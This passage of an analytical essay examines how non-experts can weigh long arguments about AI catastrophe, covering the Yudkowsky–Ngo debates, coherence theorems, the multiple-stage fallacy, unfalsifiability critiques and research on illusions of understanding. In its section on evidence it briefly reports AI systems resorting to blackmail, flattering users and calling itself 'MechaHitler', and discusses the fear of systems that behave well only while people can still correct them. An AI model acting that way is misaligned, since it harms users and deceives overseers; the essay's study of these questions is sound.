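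A defender of step 2 could respond that the policy still makes the agent look like a utility maximiser, because an agent that took the sea and then refused Rome behaved just as it would have if it had ranked the sea highest all along. This is reasonable for any single series of choices. But the same agent could have kept Rome with the dollar instead, so nobody could have written down the right utility function in advance, and an argument about what future AI systems will do needs to work in advance. Thornley's objection doesn't show that capable AI systems will have incomplete preferences or be safe, but it does mean that an evaluator who hears "the theorems prove it" should ask which theorem is meant.

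### Can a listener know which way they are wrong?

Since Yudkowsky couldn't convey the specifics, he argued without them that someone who doesn't know what theorem-proving and manipulating people have in common will think they are more separate than they are. In his view, Ngo could therefore infer that he was overestimating how far an AI could get at science without becoming dangerous, and correct for it, even if he never learned what the common structure was. Yudkowsky said he makes this kind of correction himself. If he can see how studying a subject would change his mind, he saves time by changing it immediately.

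The reasoning is valid if its premise is true. A consistent person's current confidence in a claim equals the average of the confidence levels they might hold after learning more, weighted by how likely each one is. So someone who is certain that further study would lower their confidence from 60% to 20% should already be at 20%.

Ngo wasn't certain, and the numbers show why that matters. Suppose a listener thinks it 60% likely that AI can do useful alignment research before it becomes dangerous. Let t be the probability they give to the claim that study would bring them down to 20%, and assume that they would otherwise stay at 60%. Their new estimate should be

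$$0.2t + 0.6(1 - t) = 0.6 - 0.4t.$$

The estimate falls to 24% if t is 90%, but only to 56% if t is 10%. The result therefore depends on how far the listener trusts a claim about arguments they haven't seen, which is what the evaluator was trying to work out in the first place.

A listener can have good grounds for a high t when everything they might be missing would shift their view in the same direction. People planning a kitchen renovation forget some of the tasks, and every forgotten task adds time, so they can safely raise their estimate without knowing what they forgot. A track record can also justify a high t. The students in Buehler's study could have allowed more time for their next project without understanding why they kept finishing late.

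Yudkowsky's argument resembles the kitchen example, because every common feature that Ngo had overlooked would bring science and power-seeking closer together. But Ngo might also have overlooked differences. He pointed out that people who don't know how human abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, adding that someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears, or the parts of the brain that serve them, would be much more inclined to assume that any thinking being must both see and hear. Ignorance can therefore lead people to overlook either similarities or differences, and knowing that they are ignorant doesn't tell them which error is larger.

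The track record was mixed too. Yudkowsky cited his debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected AI to need separate training in many specific domains. GPT-3 generalised more widely than even Yudkowsky had argued. Ngo accepted this as evidence for Yudkowsky over Hanson, but thought GPT-3 also counted somewhat against Yudkowsky's view, since it could reason without being very agentic.

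In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky returned to the argument with a new example. Some forecasters had estimated how much computation human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. Yudkowsky thought that anyone who learned specific facts about how such an AI used computation would trust the comparison less. Similarly, people know a lot about how bodies and computers use energy, so nobody would estimate the energy use of one from that of the other.

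Ngo replied with an example of learning more and moving away from Yudkowsky's view. He had once found it fairly compelling to argue that humans shot ahead of other animals quickly by evolutionary standards, and that AI would do something similar. After looking into the specifics, he decided that a sudden growth of culture had caused part of the jump, and that this wouldn't happen again when people train AI. Yudkowsky disagreed, arguing among other reasons that people can run more and more of an AI but can't join brains together. Ngo said that looking into the details had made him believe that argument less, too.

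Soares told Yudkowsky that Ngo was asking him to clarify the claim or back down from it. Yudkowsky said that he didn't know how to make the abstract argument for exactly what Ngo cared about, partly because he didn't understand Ngo's model. He also said he wouldn't give the specifics, because publishing his ideas about how to build powerful AI would be a disservice to the world if they were right, and any argument based on them would be unsound if they were wrong. Homework wouldn't help with this second obstacle, since he was keeping the specifics secret.

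Someone with a false theory can make the same argument from a known direction of error. The inventor of a perpetual motion machine can sincerely tell a physicist that anyone who studied the design would become less sceptical. The inventor may even point to people who studied it and were persuaded. But those who found it silly will have stopped early, so the people who finished are mostly converts. An evaluator would need to hear from those who gave up, and from insiders who learned everything and still disagreed.

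### What did the theory predict?

In their second published conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions that people had made using expected utility theory, because he wanted evidence he could judge with the understanding he already had. Yudkowsky first cited the Apollo programme, in which people whom evolution had shaped to run around the savannah went to the moon. When Ngo said that he was asking about predictions, Yudkowsky replied that people will care about some outcomes more than others, won't consider every possibility equally likely, and will tend to choose whatever has a good chance of getting them what they most want. He added that if a regulation stops someone from making money, they will look for a way round it.

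Ngo gave these little weight, because any theory can fit what everyone already knows. Yudkowsky had also predicted that a large neural network trained until it could solve many new problems would put weights on outcomes and on the paths that lead to them, but in 2021 nobody could check that. Ngo thought people had often been misled by theories that fit existing data very well, and that testing advance predictions was about the only reliable protection scientists had found.

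Yudkowsky answered that the theory's predictions seem trivial only because people already knew them from common sense. Evolutionary psychology predicts that people will enjoy sex, which everybody already knew, but without evolution creatures would have no more reason to enjoy reproducing than rolling down hills. He also said that people have only two examples of general optimisers to learn from, so anyone who refuses to reason from them will end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that having so few examples made it worse that nobody had used the theory to discover anything new about those two.

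Yudkowsky has a fair point about common sense, since a theory does gain support from explaining familiar facts that its rivals don't. But he also said he would love to have a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions, and that if this were thermodynamics, there would be no debate and he would just say that perpetual motion machines don't work. This concession weakens his earlier comparison between his listeners and people who design such machines. A physicist can reject a new design without looking at it because thermodynamics has passed so many tests. Yudkowsky didn't claim that kind of support for his theory, so a listener with a new proposal could reasonably expect him to refute that particular proposal.

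Ngo explained this more fully in the comments under the published transcript. He thinks the hardest part of developing a theory that unifies many different domains is making it clear and coherent enough to be wrong. Most such theories fall short of that, in his view, and are better treated as metaphors. Expected utility is precise in small artificial problems like the one with A, B and C, but he wasn't sure it was still a theory when applied to the rest of the world. Fluid dynamics isn't a theory of the economy just because money flows and an economy can be more or less turbulent. He thought Yudkowsky should ideally explain the full abstraction. Because that was so difficult, Ngo asked instead for impressive predictions, which someone with only a metaphor would struggle to make.

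Ngo added that Yudkowsky should certainly trust his own intuitions, but he was asking what other people should believe if they don't have time to absorb them. He said those people need some other sign that the intuitions match reality.

#### Is probability theory a fair comparison?

Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was applying the wrong standard. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world, and astronomers eventually used it to find Neptune. Probability theory, like arithmetic and calculus, is instead a valid way to reason, and nobody should have asked Newton to prove that calculus was powerful before he used it on the planets. Yudkowsky said the right question is how we know that some real thing is close to the abstraction.

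He is right that these are different kinds of ideas. Nobody needs an experiment to see that u(A) can't be greater than itself. But his own question is empirical, and steps 3 to 7 all depend on the answer. Calculus works on planets because astronomers can say exactly which quantities stand for position and speed, whereas nobody has said as precisely which part of a trained network stands for its utility function. Yudkowsky thought that properly explaining the difference between the two kinds of idea would take a whole series of posts, which he didn't have time to write.

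Ngo's demand for precision can go too far, and he relies on imprecise concepts himself. In Filan's interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he said that we know the rough shape of the concept of general intelligence but don't understand how it works in detail. He hoped that a precise theory would come later, as it did for energy, which was important for understanding the industrial revolution before anyone had defined it properly. The same could happen with consequentialism. That would be a good reason to take the idea seriously now, but Yudkowsky relied on it for a stronger conclusion. He put humanity's chance of being saved by what he called a miracle at less than 10%, and a vague concept can't support that much confidence without other evidence.

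#### A prediction about bacteria

Another commenter tried to give Ngo the kind of prediction he had asked for. Bacteria can often turn substance A into substance B and back again. If both conversions use energy, a bacterium that ran them at the same time would use up energy without gaining any A or B, like the agent that lost 3 dollars. The commenter predicted that we can assign a value to every substance in the cell, including its energy supply, such that the cell suppresses any reaction that lowers the total value.

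Let a and b be the values of substances A and B, and e the value of the energy that each conversion uses. The cell should only turn A into B if b is at least a + e, and should only turn B into A if a is at least b + e. Adding these two conditions shows that both can hold only if 2e is no greater than zero, which is impossible if energy is worth anything. So the cell must suppress at least one of the two reactions. With hundreds of reactions, it would be much less obvious whether any set of values fits, but biologists could find out by measuring which reactions run. The commenter made this prediction without having seen any results. Stored resources such as fat would extend the test to probabilities, because their value should be a weighted sum of their values in different possible futures.

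Ngo called this a very useful example. Someone else objected that the theory could explain away a failed prediction, since the commenter also expected that in such cases the cell would usually turn out to be spending energy on something useful that biologists had missed. The commenter replied that this could be tested too, and that if biologists looked and found nothing, it would count heavily against the theory. That seems a good answer, since physicists would also look for a hidden energy source before giving up thermodynamics.

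The prediction shows that expected utility can yield testable claims about a real system, which is more than Ngo had got from the conversation. It gives much less support to the argument about AI. Biologists already expect natural selection to discourage waste, so they might predict much of the same behaviour without any utility theory. The commenter also thought that consistent utilities and consequentialism can each occur without the other. Even if a bacterium's metabolism were perfectly consistent, we would learn very little from it about whether an AI that is good at science will also try to outwit people.

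### Writing the list without being asked

In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. He began by admitting that he had repeatedly failed to organise such a list well, because readers have different objections and each wants their own answered first. Near the end he wrote that core alignment researchers need to understand the arguments well enough to write the list from scratch, without prompting, and that reading it and agreeing isn't enough.

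This makes some sense. Feynman's students could repeat what they had learned about polarised light, but a test that asked them to find their own examples would have shown that they didn't understand it. People who agree with a list may only be responding to how confident it sounds.

However, evaluators can't do much with the criterion. They would need the missing background to judge a list, and new candidates can borrow from the one Yudkowsky has published. The test also mixes up understanding with agreement, because someone who understood every item but thought half of them were mistaken would never have written that list. Yudkowsky partly allows for this by saying that some of his analysis is bound to be wrong, and that finding and fixing the mistakes takes the same ability as writing the list. By that standard, a good objection from Ngo would be evidence that he understood. But an evaluator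 who can't follow the argument couldn't tell whether an objection was correct or missed the point, and would have to take Yudkowsky's word for it or Ngo's.

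## Why distrust a long argument that one cannot follow?

An evaluator who can't follow an argument can decline to act on it, even if they haven't found a mistake. Sceptics think this is often the right choice. Their simplest reason is that the more uncertain steps an argument has, the less likely it is that all of them are right.

### Small errors add up

If an argument has 20 steps, and each is independently 95% likely to be right, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. An evaluator could find every step convincing and still expect a mistake somewhere.

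| Chance that each step is right | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

One bad estimate can do even more damage. In *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, discusses Robin Hanson's case for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Hanson lists ten propositions that together imply signing up is worthwhile, and gives each a probability of between 50% and 80%. Even at 80% each, the chance that all ten are true is only 11%. If the correct probability for one of them were 1 in 100,000, that chance would drop to about 1 in 750,000. An equally unlikely eleventh condition that Hanson hadn't thought of would lower it about as much.

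However, 36% is the chance that every step is right, and a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it fails. If an evaluator would still give the conclusion a 10% chance in that case, their overall estimate should be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.10, or about 42%.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky argues that multiplying in this way often makes likely things look unlikely. His example is an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, and so about 2% overall. Yudkowsky pointed out that once Trump had passed the first four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%.

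Yudkowsky says the main mistake is judging each stage without assuming that the earlier ones went well. If Trump passed four stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so he would probably do well in the other two. Yudkowsky adds that people struggle to change their minds enough when they only imagine a surprise.

The steps of an argument can depend on one another in the same way. Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that a researcher understands the subject well enough to get each step right 99% of the time, and otherwise expects only 79%. Each step considered alone still has a 95% chance of being right. But the chance that all 20 are right is

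$$0.8 \times 0.99^{20} + 0.2 \times 0.79^{20} \approx 0.66.$$

The chance that all 20 steps are right rises from 36% to 66% because most mistakes would come from researchers who didn't understand the subject, and they would probably make several. If the first 19 steps are right, the evaluator should be about 99% sure of the last one.

Yudkowsky also complains that people forget there may be several routes to the same outcome. If two independent arguments each have a 36% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.64², or 59%. But two arguments for the same conclusion usually share some steps. If each has twenty steps and they share ten, the chance is only 50%.

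Finally, people dislike giving probabilities close to 0 or 1, so a determined sceptic can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into more stages.

#### Is it really a fallacy?

Multiplying probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier stages into account, so "fallacy" only fits misuse of the method. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, calls the fallacy "purported" and allows that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance.

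Yudkowsky's harshest words were for a blog post that estimated the chance of cryonics working. Its writer, jefftk, replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that a footnote had explained that each estimate was conditional on the earlier stages. He had also wanted cryonics to work, so he had no motive for adding stages. He agreed that imagining a series of surprises is hard, but still thought estimating stage by stage was a good method. Businesses often estimate how many people will complete a process by estimating each step, which he said works much better than guessing the final figure. In the comments on his Facebook post, someone who had made predictions for a forecasting project said that its best forecasters used the method all the time.

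People may also multiply the probabilities of separate stages too rarely. The philosopher Tim van Gelder (2016), in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, suggested that Yudkowsky's analysis could help explain this. People who are used to situations where success at one stage makes the next more likely may reason the same way about stages that are independent.

#### Both sides can be accused of it

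One common argument for pessimism is that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, because afterwards the AI will be too powerful to correct. In *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an invented dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir says that two dozen things might change at that point, and that people can't solve so many problems without practice. His opponent, Simplicia, asks whether he is committing the fallacy he condemns in others. If developers have an independent 95% chance of handling each of 24 changes, their overall chance is 29%. But if the changes are closely related, it might be 90%. To reach 90% by multiplying, someone would have to give each change a 99.6% chance, which would sound absurdly overconfident.

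Simplicia adds that the same reasoning would have shown that nobody could build an AI that makes pictures, because it has to learn about hands, birds and pleasing colours. One reader replied that developers had many attempts, since nothing terrible happens when a picture is bad. Another suggested looking at how developers have dealt with earlier problems. A team that has only ever fixed problems after they appeared will probably fail to prevent the next one, while a team that has repeatedly seen problems coming gives more reason for hope. This is a better way to judge how the stages depend on one another than arguing over whether to multiply.

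A philosophy blogger who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* used five stages to reach a low estimate.

1. There is a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents.
2. If someone does, there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will prevent a catastrophe.
3. If it doesn't, there is a 70% chance that more sophisticated methods will.
4. If they fail too, there is a 60% chance that a frightening near miss will make people shut the systems down.
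5. If that doesn't happen, there is a 20% chance that the AI won't be able to defeat humanity.

Multiplying the chances that each protection fails gives 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 2.6%.

Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accused the reviewer of the multiple-stage fallacy. The reviewer had made each figure conditional on the earlier ones, but Harms replied that people can say they are doing this without really doing it. At the third stage, for example, if ordinary training has failed, then alignment is harder than the reviewer expected, so the more sophisticated methods may well fail too. Lowering their chance of success from 70% to 40% doubles the final figure to about 5%. Harms also listed failures that the five stages leave out, such as one rogue AI among many safe ones, or people using an obedient AI to commit an atrocity.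 The reviewer had estimated the risk of misuse separately, at 8%.

Harms showed that the same method can easily produce a pessimistic answer. If humanity has to survive superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, and we give it a reasonable-sounding 99% chance each year, we get a 63% chance that AI will kill everyone. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that long lists of routes to disaster cause a similar problem. Twenty independent routes with a modest 5% chance each give a 64% chance of disaster.

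Evaluators who can't follow an argument will struggle to use any of these corrections. They don't know which steps depend on one another or which routes share a premise, so they can't tell whether 36% is much too low or much too high.

### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Karnofsky proposes limiting how much any uncertain chain of reasoning can affect a decision. He contrasts two styles of thinking. In sequence thinking, people break a decision into questions, make their best guess on each, and accept whatever follows. In cluster thinking, they look at the decision from several perspectives and give more weight to the robust ones, those whose conclusions would probably not change if people learned more.

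GiveWell's example compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each saves per dollar, then reduces the estimates to allow for doubts. They halve the vaccination charity's estimate twice and cut the space charity's by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn. This leaves a quarter of the first estimate and one eight-thousandth of the second. The space charity still ranks higher if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which it easily could be, given how many people might live in space one day.

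A cluster thinker would count the high estimate as one point in favour of the space charity. But the vaccination charity has more reliable estimates, a better organisation and more support from experts, so they would choose it instead. If an argument is uncertain enough, they give it the same weight whether it concludes that one cause is ten times or 100,000 times as important as another.

Karnofsky asks us to imagine a drunk person who has thought of an excellent reason to jump from a height. Trying to correct for being drunk wouldn't help much, because the person would still be drunk when choosing the correction. The person needs a rule against unusual and extreme actions that holds however good the reason seems. Someone assessing an unfamiliar subject has a milder version of this problem.

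The rule is harder to apply to AI than to jumping, because it isn't obvious which action is unusual. Governments rarely stop the development of a whole technology, so stopping AI looks extreme. But building machines more capable than people would be unusual too. Someone who distrusts long arguments should also distrust an argument that building them will turn out well. Harms points out that the story in which humans stay in power could fail in ways nobody has listed.

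#### Missing the arguments that are true

Karnofsky acknowledges that this caution led him to resist some ideas he later came to see as extremely important. They were the case for helping people in poor countries rather than rich ones, claims about the benefits of letting workers move between countries, and some views about global catastrophic risks. All of these at first looked to him like naive chains of logic, but he came to think that their supporters had done much more research than he had realised.

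He thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, because it helps people come up with ideas that conflict with conventional wisdom, but he prefers cluster thinking for the final decision. An evaluator can follow this advice by paying people to investigate a strange argument before acting on its conclusion.

Besides repeating the argument, someone trying to persuade a cluster thinker can provide better evidence for an estimate that both sides already accept, or show that a completely different line of reasoning reaches the same conclusion. Karnofsky took the argument for giving in poor countries more seriously after learning that aid agencies had helped to eradicate smallpox, although this didn't answer any particular objection.

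### Ignoring arguments that seem convincing

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for a more drastic policy. A person who can't tell good long arguments from bad ones may be right not to act on any of them, however convincing they seem.

To see when distrust makes sense, suppose 5% of the long arguments you hear for surprising conclusions are sound, and you find 90% of the sound ones convincing. How much you can infer from your reaction to an argument depends on how often unsound ones convince you too.

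| Share of unsound arguments that convince you | Chance that an argument is sound, given that it convinced you |
|---|---|
| 90% | 5% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 2% | 70% |

For someone in the first row, being convinced by an argument is no evidence that it is correct, so they lose nothing by ignoring the feeling, whereas someone in the last row would lose good evidence. Most people probably move between rows as they change subjects, and an excellent judge of arguments in economics may be very bad at judging arguments about neural networks.

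Someone in the first row who ignores every argument will miss the 5% that are sound. Acting on all of them would be better only if the benefit of acting on a sound argument were more than 19 times the harm of acting on an unsound one. People who believe that AI may kill everyone can reasonably say that the benefit of preventing this is far greater than that. But anyone can describe a disaster big enough to meet this condition. A listener who accepted this reply would have to act on every such argument, even if one was for stopping AI to save humanity and another was for speeding it up for the same reason. Large stakes are a good reason to investigate an argument, but they don't make it more likely to be sound.

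### How a view can escape criticism

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Johan Braeckman describe "immunising strategies", which protect a belief from arguments and evidence against it. The reply that a critic is missing context can become such a strategy if people use it against every objection.

Critics of religion call it the "courtier's reply" when someone dismisses an objection because the objector hasn't read enough about the subject. The name alludes to *The Emperor's New Clothes*. A critic says that the emperor is naked, and a courtier replies that the critic hasn't read the learned books about the emperor's wardrobe. The critic hasn't read them, but is still right that the emperor is naked.

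The courtier's reply is sometimes fair. If someone rejects evolution because no monkey has ever given birth to a human, a biologist can reasonably recommend a textbook. Evidence could still count against the biologist's view, such as fossils in the wrong layers of rock. The reply becomes a problem when a critic reads the textbook, returns with a better objection, and is told to read another.

People can use the concept of inferential distance to protect an argument from criticism. One reader of Yudkowsky's essays concluded that listeners should suspect inferential distance whenever an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even seems ridiculous, because distance is much more likely than a real flaw. This is sensible advice for a student with a physics textbook, because thousands of people have already checked the physics. But if we followed it everywhere, we would explain away real gaps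 too. Readers who found a gap in the health agencies' claim about 5-micron particles, for example, would have wrongly blamed themselves.

*The Incomprehensibility Bluff* lists signs that a speaker may be hiding a lack of substance. They include:

- using technical terms where ordinary words would do just as well
- refusing to explain the theory when asked
- treating the request for an explanation as foolish
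- sounding very confident about a subject on which people can usually have little confidence.

Good manners help a bluffer, because telling someone that their theory makes no sense is ruder than disagreeing with it. The essay recommends asking for a simpler explanation and, if none comes, saying openly that the theory doesn't make sense. Others who were too embarrassed to speak may then admit that they didn't understand it either.

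Honest experts can show the same signs. When a commenter objected that every field uses needless jargon, the essay's author agreed that it was a matter of degree. Yudkowsky is a difficult case because he was very confident and kept some of his reasons secret, but he also answered Ngo's questions for hours. The signs can help an evaluator decide where to ask more questions, but they don't show whether Yudkowsky's conclusion is right.

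### Who bothers to criticise?

Supporters of a long argument may point out that few people who know it well have refuted it. Nintil, a blog that has covered the risks of AI, argues that this is weak evidence, because someone who finds the premises implausible has no good reason to spend months learning the background. For example, most people reject homeopathy without reading its journals, and they are right to do so.

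An argument can have much more support among people who have studied it than among people who have only heard a summary, simply because those who find it plausible are more likely to study it. Suppose 1,000 people hear a summary, and 100 of them find the argument plausible. Half of those 100 go on to study it, but only 2% of the other 900 do. If nobody changes their mind, 50 supporters and 18 critics will have studied the argument. Support is then 74% in this group, compared with 10% among everyone who heard the summary. These numbers would be the same whether the argument was brilliant or worthless, so an evaluator should ask how many people changed their minds after studying it, and in which direction.

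One newcomer to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, recalled reading about an AI that turns everything into paperclips and an AI that rapidly makes itself smarter, deciding the whole idea was stupid, and giving up on it. They reconsidered after finding Nintil's version of the argument, which avoids such scenarios and starts from premises that most people already accept, such as that computers are fast, remember a great deal, and can beat people at strategy games. Nobody would have found out what they thought of the longer argument if they hadn't come across this one.

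The forecaster Nuño Sempere made a similar point about arguments in a 2023 essay. A community of clever people had spent years looking for reasons to worry about AI, and no comparable community had spent as long looking for reasons not to. An evaluator might therefore hear more good arguments for worry because more people had looked for them. Sempere also distrusted long chains of reasoning that use fuzzy concepts. For example, "Goodhart" has modest and ambitious meanings, and an argument can shift between them from one step to the next.

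Selection doesn't make the pessimists' conclusion false. The pessimists also have some well-informed critics, including Ngo and Thornley, so evaluators don't have to guess what such critics would say. But people still have to come across the criticism. A LessWrong user who thought highly of one critical essay said they hadn't seen anyone share or discuss it there. Another user suspected this was because people distrusted its authors.

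### Is the case for AI catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), founded Mechanize, an AI company. They begin the essay by saying that their critics expect their work to destroy the world. They have a commercial interest in the debate, because Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the development of more powerful AI. This is a reason to check their claims carefully, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

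Barnett and colleagues accept that Yudkowsky and Soares can't provide direct evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence. But Yudkowsky and Soares base their prediction on a theory about how training gives AI systems their motives, and people train AI systems all the time. Barnett and colleagues think the theory should therefore also make testable predictions about earlier systems. If it doesn't, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable". They compare Yudkowsky and Soares's book to theology because, they say, it supports a prediction about the end of the world with parables and long chains of abstract reasoning about beings that don't exist.

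Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developers trained it to sound friendly and many different goals could lead to the same behaviour. Barnett and colleagues also object to this argument. They reply that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office could be planning to poison everyone, but we don't take that possibility seriously without specific evidence.

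This is a good reply to anyone who treats friendliness as a sign of hidden malice, but it is weaker against the claim that friendliness tells us little. The colleague's cookies tell us more because we already know a lot about what people are like, and because nobody has spent months adjusting the colleague's brain until the colleague looked generous.

Yudkowsky and Soares do offer some evidence from existing systems in the book's online appendix. Their six examples include Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. They say we should expect such behavior if AI systems have alien motives. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, antisemitism and flattery are all very human. Neither side says what it would have accepted beforehand as a sign of alien rather than human motives, so the examples don't help much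 in deciding between the two views.

Barnett and colleagues say that the theory is untestable, but also that the friendly behaviour of current systems counts against it. Both can't be true of the same theory. The complaint about untestability makes more sense if it is about the theory's defenders, whom they accuse of deciding after each new result that they had expected it all along.

#### What defenders reply

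A commenter on a copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues objected specifically to the demand for empirical evidence, noting that Yudkowsky had written about this kind of demand years earlier. An argument can support a conclusion without a new experiment, as mathematical proofs do, but most of the steps in the argument from money pumps to dangerous AI are empirical claims.

Other defenders say that the prediction isn't false just because nobody can test it yet. An engineer can warn that a bridge will collapse under a load it has never carried. But we believe the engineer because engineers have tested the theory many times on other bridges and beams. The example therefore supports Barnett and colleagues' request for success in cases we can already observe.

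Another defence is that a theory can only be tested against a particular rival. Barnett has made the same complaint about MIRI elsewhere, and someone replied with a story about a dog in a burning house. People who say the fire will kill the dog also predict that it will spread, so they can quickly refute anyone who expects it to go out. They can't quickly refute someone who agrees that the fire will spread but thinks the dog will survive. Neither side has made an early prediction that the other rejects, so the two views are equally untestable.

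This is a fair point about opponents who expect AI to become very powerful but not dangerous. However, it only works if both sides commit to a testable claim. It is easy to test a theory that the sky is green, or that it isn't, but not a theory that it might be any colour. Comparing that last theory with the other two doesn't make it better.

The strongest defence is that the important test comes too late. Developers can learn a lot by correcting weak systems, but the pessimists fear a system that behaves well only while people can still correct it, and so passes every earlier test. Barnett and colleagues expect a long intermediate period in which AI systems can resist control in some situations but not others, giving people time to notice problems and fix them. If they are right, people will be able to test some of the pessimists' claims before it is too late.

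Harms says that researchers do find signs of misbehaviour when they look for them. But he is clear that even if they found none, he wouldn't believe today's language models were aligned, because he thinks human values are too complex and fragile for current training to capture. This may be a reasonable position, but it limits how much he can learn from misbehaviour.

Suppose someone is 80% confident that current methods will produce dangerously misaligned AI. They think today's systems are 90% likely to misbehave in tests if this is true, and 60% likely if it is false.

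| Result of the tests | Chance of this result | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The systems misbehave | 84% | 86% |
| The systems behave well | 16% | 50% |

Their confidence rises by 6 points if the systems misbehave, so it has to fall by 30 points if the systems behave well. A pessimist who wouldn't lower their confidence at all after good behaviour can't raise it after seeing blackmail either. Harms could accept a fall from 80% to 50% and still truthfully say that he doesn't believe the systems are aligned. To check whether a view is open to evidence, an evaluator can therefore ask how much a good result would change it, preferably before anyone runs the test.

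## Can speakers or listeners feel whether understanding is real?

An evaluator who can't check an argument may still feel that it is deep, and its author may feel sure they explained it well. Psychologists have measured how often feelings like these are wrong. None of their experiments used arguments about AI alignment, and most used much simpler material, such as songs, zippers and company accounts. But there is no obvious reason to expect people to judge themselves more accurately on a harder subject.

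### Speakers think they get more across than they do

In 1990 Elizabeth Newton, a psychology doctoral student at Stanford, asked people to choose from a list of 25 well-known songs and tap the rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name the tune. According to The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners*, listeners named three of the 120 songs tapped, or 2.5%. The tappers had expected them to name far more, presumably because the tappers could hear the melody in their heads while the listeners heard only knocking.

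Newton never published the study, so it is better as an illustration than as a measurement. Every tapper had a real song in mind, and someone with a sound argument could likewise convey almost nothing yet believe the explanation had gone quite well.

Boaz Keysar and Anne Henly tested ordinary speech in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002). They gave people ambiguous sentences such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", told them which meaning to convey, and asked them afterwards whether the listener had understood. Speakers consistently overestimated how often listeners had understood them. The University of Chicago Chronicle reported that speakers did this even when the researchers warned them about the ambiguity, because they thought their intonation had made the meaning clear.

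Warnings therefore may not help alignment researchers much either. Many of them have had such a warning for years in *Illusion of Transparency*, a post on the forum LessWrong that cites this experiment.

Keysar and Henly also tested people who overheard the speaker and knew the intended meaning. These overhearers didn't systematically overestimate how well the speaker had conveyed it, so part of the speakers' error must come from trying to communicate, not only from knowing the answer. This suggests that a colleague who knows an argument but isn't explaining it can judge better than the explainer whether a listener has followed. Soares was in roughly that position when he moderated the conversations between Yudkowsky and Ngo, and he told Yudkowsky what Ngo was really asking for.

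### Listeners overrate it too

Speakers can't always rely on listeners to say when something isn't clear, because listeners may overestimate their understanding even more than speakers do. Lau and colleagues tested this with ambiguous Chinese phrases, and Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* quotes their figures. Speakers thought listeners had understood them 70% of the time, and listeners thought they had understood 85% of the time, but the true figure was about 44%. The researchers then played recordings to 120 Americans who didn't know Chinese, and gave them the phrases and possible meanings in English. The Americans also overestimated their understanding.

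Listeners can overestimate their understanding more when a language sounds familiar. In *Can Italians Understand Spanish?* (2026), Italian speakers overestimated their understanding of Spanish more than their understanding of Northern Jiangsu Chinese, and Mandarin speakers did the reverse. Both groups felt more confident with the language closer to their own, and this confidence accounted for the larger error.

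If the same is true of technical language, arguments that use everyday words in special senses will be the most misleading. Unlike "level-6 number", the words "simple", "airborne", "goal" and "consequentialism" all sound familiar, so a listener may nod through an argument that uses them without asking what the speaker means. A speaker who sees the listener nodding then has even less reason to go back and explain an earlier step.

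### The curse of knowledge

The "curse of knowledge" is the difficulty people have in ignoring what they know when they predict the judgement of someone who doesn't know it. Economists had reason to doubt that such errors matter outside a laboratory, since people might take more care when money is at stake. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber tested this possibility in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (1989).

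The researchers first showed 51 business students reports on eight real companies, written at the start of 1980, and paid them for accurate predictions of each company's earnings per share that year. They then showed the same reports to other students, this time with the actual earnings filled in, and asked them what the first group had predicted on average. They measured the curse like this:

$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{guess about the first group} - \text{first group's average prediction}}{\text{actual earnings} - \text{first group's average prediction}}$$

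Suppose the first group predicted $3 on average and the company earned $4. An informed student who guesses that the first group predicted $3 has a bias of 0. One who guesses $4 has a bias of 1, and is behaving as if everyone had known the answer. A guess of $3.50 gives a bias of 0.5.

Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies, illustrates how the error can arise. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979. According to the report, an acquisition had lowered that figure by about 30 cents and would matter less in 1980. The company then earned $3.66 in 1980. Anyone who knows this result can add 30 cents to $3.37 and think the report made it easy to predict, but to a reader who doesn't know it, the acquisition is just one detail among many. People who write long arguments probably leave clues like this all the time, which seem obvious only to someone who already knows where the argument is going.

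Camerer and colleagues then tried three remedies.

- Money. Nineteen students could earn a dollar for each guess within 10% of the right answer, and still showed the bias.
- Feedback. Thirteen others had the same incentive and also learned the right answer after each guess. They did no better.
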